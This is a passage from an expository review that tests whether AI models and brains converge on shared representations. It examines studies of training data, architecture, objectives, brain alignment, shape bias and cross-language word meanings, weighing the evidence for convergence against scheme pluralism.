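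Raugel and colleagues made a much larger change by training three copies of the same DINOv3 design from scratch on different kinds of images. Each copy trained on 10 million images, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. They compared each network's representations of everyday scenes with the brain activity of people looking at the same scenes. The kind of image affected all three measures of similarity to the brain, and the most brain-like networks were large ones trained on many everyday photographs. Since the three copies had the same design and amount of training, the difference between them must come from the data.

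This is good evidence that a human-like way of representing scenes depends partly on training with the kinds of images people see. It is weaker evidence for plural conceptual schemes, because Raugel and colleagues tested the satellite and cell networks on scenes unlike anything in their training. A person who had only ever looked through a microscope might also do badly on such scenes at first.

Most of these comparisons lack a scale. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, shows how to build one. The ceiling is the similarity between two models that learned the same language from different starting values, and the floor is the similarity between models that learned from entirely separate data in different languages. The floor need not be zero, since some speech sounds are very similar across languages. For images and text, researchers have ceilings but no comparable floor,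 because they have no large language model trained on data separate from the human record that image models also draw on.

### When each modality has its own information

Models trained on separate datasets can still receive much the same information. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) used artificial data to vary how much information two networks shared. They gave each network a list of features. Some features appeared in both lists, and the others in only one. Each network learned to predict a label, and the researchers controlled how many of the features that determined the label were shared. They also distorted the second network's data in a series of steps, so that the two kinds of data looked very different even when they contained the same information.

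The highest CKA between any pair of networks fell as the label depended more on unshared features. Deeper networks could undo the distortion and become more similar, but this worked well only when they shared most of the relevant information. Greater depth still improved predictions in every case. So networks could become more capable without becoming more alike when each needed information that the other lacked.

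Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then trained networks of various depths on real recordings and correlated each network's performance with its similarity to a network for another modality. The table shows the range of these correlations across pairs of modalities.

| Task | Correlation of similarity with performance |
|---|---|
| Recognising digits from images and speech | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Detecting sarcasm in television shows | 0.01 to 0.53 |
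| Detecting humour in videos | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| Judging sentiment in videos | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| Recognising emotions in videos | −0.37 to −0.15 |

A picture of a seven and a recording of the word "seven" contain the same relevant fact, and the networks that did better on such data were also more alike. For emotions, where a face may reveal what the words don't, the better networks were slightly less alike. Sarcasm is an exception to this pattern. Ramidi and Scharp call it a canonical case in which tone and facial expression carry information that the words lack, yet all its correlations between performance and similarity were positive.

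The same team also deleted characters from the Wikipedia captions and replaced parts of the pictures with noise, and the similarity between image and language models fell. This is weaker evidence, because damaging a caption removes shared information without adding any that is unique to text.

Together with the artificial data, these results support the idea that shared information sets a ceiling. But they don't show how the information came to be shared. Both modalities might contain it because they reflect the same world, or because people add it when they write captions.

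### Molecules and materials

Scientific models seem to avoid this problem, because their training data describes matter rather than consisting of captions written by people. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, using the hybrid of CKA and neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues had tried. Some of the models take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, while others take a line of text that lists a molecule's atoms and bonds.

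For small molecules, specialised text models and models of atomic positions were more similar to each other than image and language models were in the original experiments. Even general-purpose language models trained on internet text were about as similar to the models of atomic positions as the specialised text models were. Among models that predict a material's energy, those with smaller errors were more similar to the best model.

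Few people would have expected internet text and the positions of atoms to lead to similar neighbourhoods, but the two descriptions of a molecule contain nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues say that the molecules in this collection were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the pattern of bonds gave a model most of the information it needed. A model that only counted a molecule's oxygen atoms would find some of the same neighbours from either description.

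The materials models learn energies and forces from calculations rather than direct measurements. These calculations use density functional theory, a method for approximating quantum mechanics, and nearly all the models learned from variants of one approximation, known as PBE. If PBE has systematic errors, accurate models will share them, much as Orzack and Sober feared. The models' agreement is therefore partly agreement about a human theory, though a very successful one.

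The MACE-OFF models show how hard it is to separate these influences. They predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little similarity to the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think this is because the MACE-OFF models learned a less general solution, since another model far outperformed them on a broader test. But the MACE-OFF models also learned from molecules instead of materials, and from calculations that used a different approximation. A closely related network trained on materials did not differ from the other models in the same way, which suggests that the difference came from the training data.

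Training data also had a clear effect elsewhere. On materials like those in their training sets, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data. On large, unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models became very similar but performed badly, because their representations left out important chemical information. Models can therefore be similar because they all miss the same information, so a high similarity score on unfamiliar data is not evidence that they have captured the structure of the world.

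Protein models learn from data that is closer to direct measurement, namely the sequences of real proteins and structures that scientists have mostly determined by experiment. Sequence models and structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as small-molecule models did in the best cases. But some of the protein models, such as ESM3, learned from both sequences and structures. Related proteins also inherit similar sequences and structures from a common ancestor, so two models could share many neighbours just by recognising protein families.

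### Galaxies

Galaxies are even further from everyday human concerns. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave 11 families of models pictures of the same galaxies from different telescopes. They also used spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. Models that better predicted a galaxy's distance, mass in stars and rate of star formation also had higher neighbour overlap between telescopes, after calibration for chance. CKA showed no such trend in most tests.

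Most of these comparisons are less independent than they seem. When two telescopes photographed a galaxy, the same network processed both pictures, so the overlap does not come from two learners with separate data. Nearly all the networks had trained on everyday images or text, so Borrell and colleagues turned the telescopes' measurements into three-colour pictures that resemble ordinary photographs.

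The comparison of pictures with spectra is a better test. It used a separate network for the spectra, and Borrell and colleagues write that this network "has never seen an image". They attribute the agreement to the physics of galaxies, since a spectrum and a picture share almost no surface features. But they list the spectrum network's training as contrastive. If that training matched spectra with pictures, the two networks were not independent.

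AstroPTv2, a network trained only on galaxy images, is perhaps the study's most useful case. Its predictions and its similarity to the other networks followed the same trends as those of networks trained on everyday photographs. Evidently, a network can learn to place roughly the same galaxies near one another without training on everyday photographs. This is one of the few results that a defender of convergence can cite against the objection that the similarity comes from people's choice of what to photograph.

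The newest study of galaxies limits what we can conclude from such agreement. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (October 2026), Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues examined every layer of 36 models across four sets of matched observations. They stress that the data are not direct measurements of galaxies. Light passes through space, often the atmosphere, and a telescope before software turns the signal into a usable picture. Each survey loses different information along the way.

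In all 139 comparisons, the neighbour overlap between surveys was above chance in at least one layer. But larger models did not have higher overlap once the researchers controlled for model width and family. The researchers also tested whether a formula that predicts a galaxy's redshift, a sign of its distance, from a model's vectors for one survey would work on the same model's vectors for another. Within a survey, the formulas had an average R² of 0.50. Across surveys, every R² was negative, with a median of −1.43, which means the formulas did worse than guessing the average redshift.

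This result comes from a very strict test. If a formula had an R² of 0.50 and a change of telescope shifted all its predictions by 1.4 standard deviations, its R² would fall to about −1.43, but it would still put the galaxies in the same order. Duraphe and colleagues therefore show that shared neighbourhoods don't guarantee a shared way of encoding a physical quantity, but not that the models disagree about which galaxies are farther away.

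### Would wider data remove the human influence?

Defenders of convergence can reply that the world causes human data. People don't invent most of what they record, and other people would correct a writer who kept calling dogs trucks. Ramidi and Scharp accept this much. The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the agreement has nothing to do with the world. It is weaker against a scheme pluralist, who can agree that the world causes the data. Ptolemaic astronomers watched the real sky, and a machine that learned only from their books would have learned a great deal about it, but it would also have learned to count the Sun as a planet.

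A further reply is that learning from many cultures, instruments and sciences should cancel out the local effects of each, but this works only if the wider data lower r in the formula for correlated witnesses. Quantity alone does not lower r, because more data average out errors that differ from source to source but not errors that the sources share. Adding Persian and Ukrainian texts may weaken the influence of English, but another billion photographs taken from eye level will not reduce the bias toward that viewpoint.

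The experiments so far give the reply mixed support. AstroPTv2 and UMA, the best of the materials models, both fit it well. UMA had the most varied training data of its kind, and other models resembled it more as they improved, though Edamadaka and colleagues had chosen it as the reference because it performed best. The bilingual models fit the reply less well, since each second language moved English concepts in its own way. But Mukherjee and colleagues added only one language at a time, so they didn't test the reply's prediction that models with many languages would agree more closely, even if each had a different selection of languages.

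Ramidi and Scharp propose testing convergence in simulated worlds, where researchers would know the underlying factors and could produce pictures, sounds and descriptions without human selection. The researchers could then remove information from one kind of data and see how agreement between the models changes. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues did a very simple version of this with artificial features, though they still chose which features mattered for the label. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest comparing data from different cultures and species.

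The models trained on the least human data, such as AstroPTv2, are narrow, but Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that do well on many tasks. Those systems have learned from the most human data. A direct test would need a broadly capable system trained without human texts, photographs or labels, and none of these experiments included one.

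## Do architecture and training objective explain the similarity?

Even if no human had selected a machine's training data, its makers would probably choose a design much like today's. Two models might then sort things alike because of how they are built. A scheme pluralist can welcome this explanation because it fits the view that the world allows many ways of sorting and that a thinker's makeup helps determine which one it uses.

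### A narrow range of designs

Nearly all large language models and many image models are *transformers*, networks that split an input into pieces and repeatedly update each piece's vector using the vectors of the other pieces. Engineers train nearly all of them by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every number in the network in the direction that most improves the training objective. The objectives are also few, and include predicting the next word, filling in a hidden part of the input, naming the object in an image, and telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

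The best-known evidence for convergence comes from models with little variation in basic design. Huh and colleagues compared how image models represent pictures with how language models represent their captions, and all of those models were transformers. Their comparison of 78 image models was more varied, but it covered only images.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" concedes that social causes may contribute to the similarity. Researchers often aim, openly or not, for systems that reason and perform like people, which could produce human-like representations "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". Another possible cause is the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for the way an idea's success depends on the available computers. Transformers, for example, consist largely of matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very quickly. A design that suited those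 chips badly might be just as good without many people finding out.

Selecting models by benchmark can also make them more similar. Suppose researchers try 100 designs and keep the five that classify ImageNet images most accurately. The five may agree about dogs and trucks partly because the researchers discarded the designs that sorted photographs in other ways.

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because networks share a preference for simple fits. That preference is also a confound, since what is simple for a network depends partly on its design. A related problem, described in *Representation Biases* (2026), is that networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones. Similar biases occur in transformers, convolutional networks and simpler designs, under various training methods. Distances between vectors depend mostly on the strongly represented features,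 so two networks could seem alike because both strongly represent the same simple features, even if they differ on complex ones that matter just as much to their answers.

But design can't be the whole explanation. Nothing in a transformer's design links a photograph of a lighthouse to the word "lighthouse". Shuffling the captions leaves both designs unchanged but lowers the models' similarity to chance, so the similarity must depend on patterns that the pictures and captions share. Design can only influence which of these patterns the models pick up. That influence is still enough for a pluralist to argue that a differently built machine would pick up others.

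### Varying one factor at a time

Ready-made models usually differ in several ways at once, so the most useful studies compare models that differ in only one. Raugel and colleagues did this by training their own versions of DINOv3. They used each network's vectors to predict people's brain activity, then averaged the correlation between predicted and actual activity over many small regions of the brain.

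In the largest network, the average correlation rose from 0.03 with random weights to 0.09 after training, so the untrained network already had about a third of the final correlation. Among four smaller networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest, with 21 million parameters, to 0.107 for the biggest, with 1.1 billion. Training raised the correlation much more than this fiftyfold increase in size did.

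Even training on images of cells or overhead images of the ground made the networks somewhat more brain-like. Raugel and colleagues suggest that all these kinds of image share some visual features. The result is modest evidence that the world contributes to the similarity. But every network was a DINOv3 model trained with the same objective, and the researchers acknowledge that other designs might behave differently.

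Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Examination of Inductive Biases Shaping High-Level Visual Representation*, compared 224 image models of varied design. When they held other factors constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, and models that learned from images alone did about as well as models that also learned from captions. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. An earlier study of 72 models, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us* (2021), also found that architecture mattered little, but found clear differences between training tasks.

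These results about tasks may be compatible, because some tasks are much more alike than others. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They gave 162 image models the same 22,248 photographs of objects and broke down each model's similarity structure into 50 dimensions. A dimension records how strongly each photograph shows some property, such as being food. Its *universality* is its average match with its counterparts in the other models, corrected for chance. The highest universality was 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same model.

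The team then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one factor. The p-value, corrected for the number of comparisons, is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if that factor had no effect.

| What differed | Models | Estimated effect on universality | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | 7% of the variance | 0.33 |
| The single task each model learned | 23 | 60% of the variance | below 0.001 |
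| Contrastive or other objectives without labels | 10 | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
| Learning from images alone, with captions, or both ways | 9 | 38% of the variance | 0.43 |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | 0.18 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This conclusion is reasonable for architecture, although the margin of error allows an effect of up to 29 per cent of the variance. It is less convincing for training objectives. Two comparisons found large effects that were not statistically significant, but they included only nine or ten models. Among models that learned a single task, the choice of task had a clear effect. Object recognition produced the most universal dimensions, and removing noise from pictures produced the least universal ones.

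Universality had almost no correlation with a model's size (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). This counts against convergence among image models. Mahner and colleagues admit that their collection favours models suited to tasks people find useful, so it may not represent the full range of possible ways to see.

Training objective mattered more than architecture or size in Ciernik and colleagues' *Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity across Datasets* (2024). They measured the similarity (CKA) between 64 image models on 23 image datasets, and tested whether the models most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. Similarities on pairs of datasets had an average correlation of 0.76. Models with the same kind of objective tended to cluster together, while architecture and size produced no obvious clusters. Models trained on captioned images were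 the most alike, whatever their architecture.

In this sample, a model's training objective was closely tied to its training data. Only models that learned from captions had trained on the largest datasets, and none of those models had trained on ImageNet. Their similarity might therefore come from the objective, the amount of data or the captions themselves. If it comes from the captions, the way people describe pictures is part of the explanation.

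The results are also evidence that success on a hard task doesn't always make models alike. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations, while on single-subject datasets, such as flowers, accurate models usually had similar ones. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs allow more than one successful strategy. For example, one network might recognise a boat by its hull and another by the water around it.

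Other studies support the finding that architecture matters little. *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined 19 networks with different architectures trained to classify ImageNet, and nine networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks. In both sets, most dimensions were particular to one network, but a minority recurred across networks and resembled brain activity. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf) compared over 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings. The project page at EPFL reports that the gaps between architectures shrink as models train on more data.

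Architecture is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these networks are alike, while the training objective remains a serious candidate. But essentially all the trained networks in these comparisons learned by gradient descent. If gradient descent itself tends to produce certain representations, comparing convolutional networks with transformers would not reveal it.

### Agreement that depends on the recipe

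Shi and colleagues proved two theorems about how training affects similarity. One concerns a *linear autoencoder*, a network that turns an input into a vector using one table of weights, E, and reconstructs the input from that vector using another, W. Many pairs of tables do this equally well, so reconstruction accuracy alone doesn't determine which pair training will find.

In the earlier example, model A's second coordinate was multiplied by 3. Suppose the encoder multiplies this coordinate by e and the decoder multiplies the result by w. The reconstruction is perfect whenever e × w = 1, so e = 1 and w = 1 works, and so does e = 3 and w = 1/3. But setting e to 3 stretches the encoded vectors so that "kitten" lies closer to "truck" than to "cat".

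Shi and colleagues consider an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It keeps the following quantity at its starting value throughout training:

EEᵀ − WᵀW

For a single coordinate, this is e² − w², which equals 0 for the weights 1 and 1, and about 8.89 for 3 and 1/3. A run that starts with a value of 0 can't end at the weights 3 and 1/3. Two runs with different random starting weights will almost certainly end up with different distances between items, and more data won't make those distances match.

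Adding *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, changes the outcome. The squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2, while those of 3 and 1/3 add up to 9.11, so the penalty is smaller for 1 and 1. With enough data, separate runs then arrive at nearly the same distances. In simulations of ordinary gradient descent without the penalty, none of 48 pairs of runs met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they had. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples or more.

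Weight decay is a common training choice that carries no information about the world, yet in this model it determines whether two networks have the same similarity structure. Two networks' distances between representations can therefore match partly because the networks were trained the same way. Networks that encode the same information can also have different distances just because they started from different weights.

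The other theorem compares two learners with different contrastive objectives, in an idealised world like that of the PMI proof. Both learn from the same kinds of pairs. With enough data, they agree on the order of all the distances but not on the distances themselves. If D₁ is the squared distance between two items for one learner, the other learner's squared distance is

D₂ = 2(1 − e^(−D₁/2t))

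Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73. So one pair of items has four times the squared distance of the other for the first learner, but only 2.2 times for the second.

If real models behaved this way, their disagreement about distances would be fairly harmless, because they would still agree on which things resemble each other most. But learners need a great deal of data to agree on the full order. In simulations with just eight test items, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order after 268 million examples, while 94 did after 17 billion.

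Several predictions failed when Shi and colleagues trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. They expected networks without weight decay to disagree often about neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs agreed. The networks with different contrastive objectives agreed less than the theorem suggests. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs failed the test for agreement even on neighbours. Adjusting for an order-preserving curve should have removed all the disagreement that remained after adjusting for a straight line, but it removed only 15 per cent. The theorems therefore show how a recipe can create or prevent agreement, but not how much of the agreement between large models comes from their recipes.

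### Same picture, different organisation

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) changed the method used to find a network's weights, which most studies keep fixed. They used small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it at every point produces the whole image.

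Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the software made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

The two kinds of network produced nearly identical images but were organised very differently inside. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation *fractured* and *entangled*, because these networks handle one regularity in several disconnected places and mix together features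 that could vary separately.

The evolved and trained networks behave identically but are organised differently, which suggests that gradient descent is a plausible shared cause of the similarity among models. If every large model learns by gradient descent, agreement among them is little evidence of what a machine produced by another kind of search would be like. A pluralist might add that only the evolved network represents the mouth as a unit.

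However, the networks were tiny, and each had to draw only one picture. A network that has to handle millions of pictures faces far more constraints, which is the main reason Huh and colleagues give for expecting convergence. Visitors to Picbreeder also chose pictures at every step, so their preferences may have helped give the evolved networks their tidy parts. It is uncertain whether large models are fractured in the same way.

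### Brains as learners of another design

Comparing models with brains might seem to show whether shared architecture and training explain the similarity between models. Brains probably don't learn by the kind of gradient descent that engineers use, and nobody designed them to suit graphics chips or score well on ImageNet. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak 2025) presents the similarity between models and brains as a "last volley" against the idea that models agree only because of similar data or architecture.

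Evidence from brains weakens the view that architecture explains the similarity between models. The properties models share are also the ones that match brains best. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects, with a correlation of 0.74. Macaques have no language, so human words can't explain their side of the match.

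The same pattern held for people's judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out, but the difference was small. Mahner and colleagues predicted 42 per cent of the choices correctly using only the more universal half of each model's dimensions, compared with 37 per cent using the other half and 33 per cent for guessing.

Brains are also less independent of the models than they appear. People took and selected the photographs that most image models learn from. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and models may be alike because they face similar tasks and data. Human vision evolved for tasks such as picking out and recognising objects, and engineers train networks to do the same. A creature or machine with other needs might not show this similarity.

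The usual method of comparison also makes similarity very easy to find. Researchers show the same pictures or text to a person and a model, find the weighted sums of the model's activations that best predict the person's brain activity, and test the prediction on new items. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found that 22 of 25 recent brain-scanning studies of language models used this approach.

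Such a fit can undo a stretch, as the later layer could in the earlier example, apart from a small effect of the penalty that researchers usually put on large weights. Two models can therefore predict brain activity equally well even if one places "kitten" closer to "cat" and the other places it closer to "truck". Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted brain activity about equally well despite clear differences in their representations, and suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible.

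*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) reports a similar problem with the order of processing. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data could have similar brain scores even though their middle layers matched the brain in drastically different ways. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine architectures with and without training. Training improved the match to the brain, and fitting the features to brain data improved it further. After both steps, all nine did about equally well, so a good score does little to show which network organises objects as the brain does.

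Showing both systems the same items can also produce some of the similarity. A network with random weights tends to give similar vectors to very similar pictures, and the early visual system tends to respond to such pictures in similar ways. This helps explain why untrained networks score above zero. Researchers therefore need to show that training adds similarity beyond what the input and the size of the network already produce.

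For language models, the evidence is mixed. López-Cardona and colleagues report several studies in which larger models predicted brain activity better. But they also describe work by Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and vector length. Once they controlled for vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another study, models trained on 100 million words matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. That conclusion seems generous, because the hypothesis predicts that similarity will keep rising with capability, and these two studies suggest it may not.

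The main result so far from a stricter method concerns brains alone. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of different photographs. They turned each person's scans into vectors and searched for a rotation that would match one person's vectors to another's, without using any picture that both had seen. A rotation is more restrictive than a weighted sum because it can't undo a stretch in the vectors.

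They then tested the rotations on 515 pictures that all eight people had seen. On average, the rotated vector for a picture was closest to the other person's vector for the same picture 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. This is strong evidence that people's visual responses share a structure. But the eight people have the same kinds of eyes and much the same brain anatomy, so they are more like copies of one network design than learners of different designs. A comparable result between a person and an image model, with no shared pictures and only a rotation allowed, would be much harder to explain by a shared design.

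## Where do models and minds differ in stable ways?

Most of the studies so far looked for agreement between systems, but disagreement can be just as informative. Suppose two capable systems represent flowers differently. If there is one best way to represent flowers, at least one system has fallen short of it, and the difference should shrink as both improve. If there are several good ways, each system's way may suit its own tasks, and the difference could last however capable they become.

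### Error or adaptation?

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) apply a version of this test to word meanings in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. On what they call the universalist view, everyday words such as "river" and "run" label concepts that people have whatever language they speak, so any differences in meaning between languages should be "random and unpredictable". On the opposing view, the differences should follow from the speakers' culture, history and location.

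Predictable differences aren't enough to establish pluralism, because errors can be predictable too. Two students who skipped the same chapter will tend to get the same exam questions wrong. In 2015, people differed systematically over whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold, but the actual dress was blue and black. A pluralist therefore needs differences that are also useful to the systems that have them and that persist as those systems improve.

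### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A tick's Umwelt consists largely of heat differences, and a bat's of echoes. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, extend the idea to neural networks. They propose that a system's constraints determine what it represents, so two systems will have similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals, energy supply and environment, and a network's include its architecture, training data and objective.

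This leads to *partial similarity*, in which some systems share some representations. For example, people and bees can both see blue light, but only bees see ultraviolet and only people see red. People, bees and bats can all detect solid obstacles. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few representations, perhaps including that of an obstacle, may be common to all animals. They think this is because all animals that move around need to avoid obstacles, not because animals are all approaching one optimal model of the world.

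They also argue that a more detailed representation can be worse. To process the whole visual field as sharply as its centre, the human brain would need to be about ten times as large. The processing would also be slow, which could be fatal for an animal that has to flee from a blurry shape resembling a predator.

The hypothesis offers an explanation for the agreement between today's models and human brains. People choose the models' data and tasks, so the models all have a roughly human Umwelt. Bosch and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis by comparing models with other species, such as mice, and by training models on neglected kinds of data, such as smells and echoes. They expect several clusters of similar systems, whereas the universal view predicts one.

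The two views are closer than this contrast suggests. Obstacles matter to every moving animal because they are solid, so the world still explains part of the agreement. The views disagree mainly about what happens when systems have different needs.

### Other species and other people

Bosch and colleagues' clearest examples come from animal senses. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in people. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that let it use the stars as a compass, and migratory birds can detect the Earth's magnetic field. These differences are predictable and useful, and it would be odd to treat them as failures to match human senses.

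But these differences between animals are weak evidence against the Platonic representation hypothesis, which covers only systems that do well on many tasks, and a moth does not. The differences also mostly concern what each animal can detect. Engineers can build instruments that detect ultraviolet light or magnetic fields, and people can add the readings to what they already know without giving up any concepts.

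Bosch and colleagues also cite a study in which patterns of brain connectivity reflected evolutionary relationships between species. They infer that closely related species have more similar representations. That inference seems too quick, because connectivity concerns which parts of a brain are active together, not how the brain represents a particular item.

Differences between people are smaller but harder to attribute to missing sense organs. Learning to read creates a brain region that responds to written words, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one that responds to Pokémon. People from different cultures can experience different visual illusions. These cases show that experience changes representations in predictable ways, but most are differences in expertise, like a sailor's ability to tell ketches from yawls, which a non-sailor can learn.

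### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between people and image networks is how much they rely on texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually named the shape, while networks often named the texture. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults and typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for networks.

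Researchers now dispute what this gap means. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the misleading texture appears in the background of the pictures as well as on the object. People also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raises the networks' scores. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people did not agree well about the textures in these pictures.

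Burgert and colleagues therefore tested 20 people and a range of networks by damaging one kind of information at a time and measuring how much of their original accuracy they kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts.

| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
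|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic network relied most on the shapes of small parts, and did so much more than people. Modern training removed much of this difference without changing the architecture, and CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, came very close to people on all four tests. Two other papers also report that training matters. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guidance from language moved networks from texture towards shape, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models leaned further towards shape than traditional classifiers did. Reliance on texture is therefore not a permanent feature of machine vision.

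Lu and colleagues made a network more human-like by changing its training images instead of making it larger, so the fact that newer networks are more like people does not necessarily support the universal view. Tim Kietzmann, a senior author on the Umwelt paper, also led this study. The images started out blurred, faint and poor in colour, as a newborn's vision is, and gradually became clearer. On a set of 1.5 million images, this raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. When they imitated only one aspect of infant vision, low sensitivity to contrast had the largest effect.

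A milder version of the training gave a shape bias of 0.70 and slightly better accuracy than normal training, 65 per cent compared with 63. A stronger version gave a shape bias of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. So a network that names objects in photographs can lose accuracy when its shape bias becomes very human-like, which suggests that some of its reliance on texture was useful.

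In a clearer case, Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. The networks for photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite or aerial images relied more on texture than the other two kinds. These differences are useful for the tasks and predictable from them, because fields and housing estates differ more in texture than in outline, and colour can help to identify diseased tissue. They also fit Mahner and colleagues' finding that the choice of task affects which dimensions a network shares with others. But the networks Burgert and colleagues trained were each narrow, so the result doesn't show that broadly capable systems would differ in the same way.

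### Do larger models answer more like people?

For broader systems, the evidence partly supports the universal view. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' answers with people's in experiments that use text, images or video. Larger models matched people better in all three, with correlations between model size and fit of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. But the models still matched people less closely than two halves of the human participants matched each other, especially on physical reasoning.

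Mistakes may reveal more than correct answers, because two systems can be right for different reasons. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examines wrong answers on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The researchers generated short programs that reproduced the wrong answers, and used features of these programs to tell human errors from machine errors. The machine errors were systematic, as a pluralist would expect, but better models made errors that were harder to tell from people's, which fits the universalist view. Since the puzzles have right answers, none of these errors was a useful alternative to the human solution.

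People and models still differ greatly on tasks that require repeated looking, such as counting regions or following tangled loops. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), people solved 96 per cent of such problems, and the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 11 per cent. Companies have released stronger models since then. The six models also tended to succeed on different problems, which looks more like patchy ability than a shared machine way of seeing.

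### Word meanings in 41 languages

Languages provide a test in which no side is simply less capable. Thompson and colleagues compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using word vectors learned separately from each language's Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", they took the 100 English words nearest to "beautiful", translated them into French, and checked whether the translations of the closest words were also the closest to "beau". "Colourful", for example, had a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", but "multicolore" had only 0.22 to "beau". The score for a meaning is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, averaged over starting from English and starting from French.

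Two sets of vectors learned from different English texts scored 0.53 on average, which gives a rough ceiling for comparisons across languages. Across languages, "food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "move" 0.14 and "branch" 0.12. Words for numbers, time and close relatives scored highest, from 0.49 to 0.84.

Agreement was highest where words form a tight system, such as counting in tens or dividing the year into twelve months. People invented these systems and other cultures adopted them. This is hard to explain by the world's own divisions, since one might then expect more agreement on animals and plants than on calendars. It doesn't fit a simple relativism either, because agreement was highest for some of the most cultural words.

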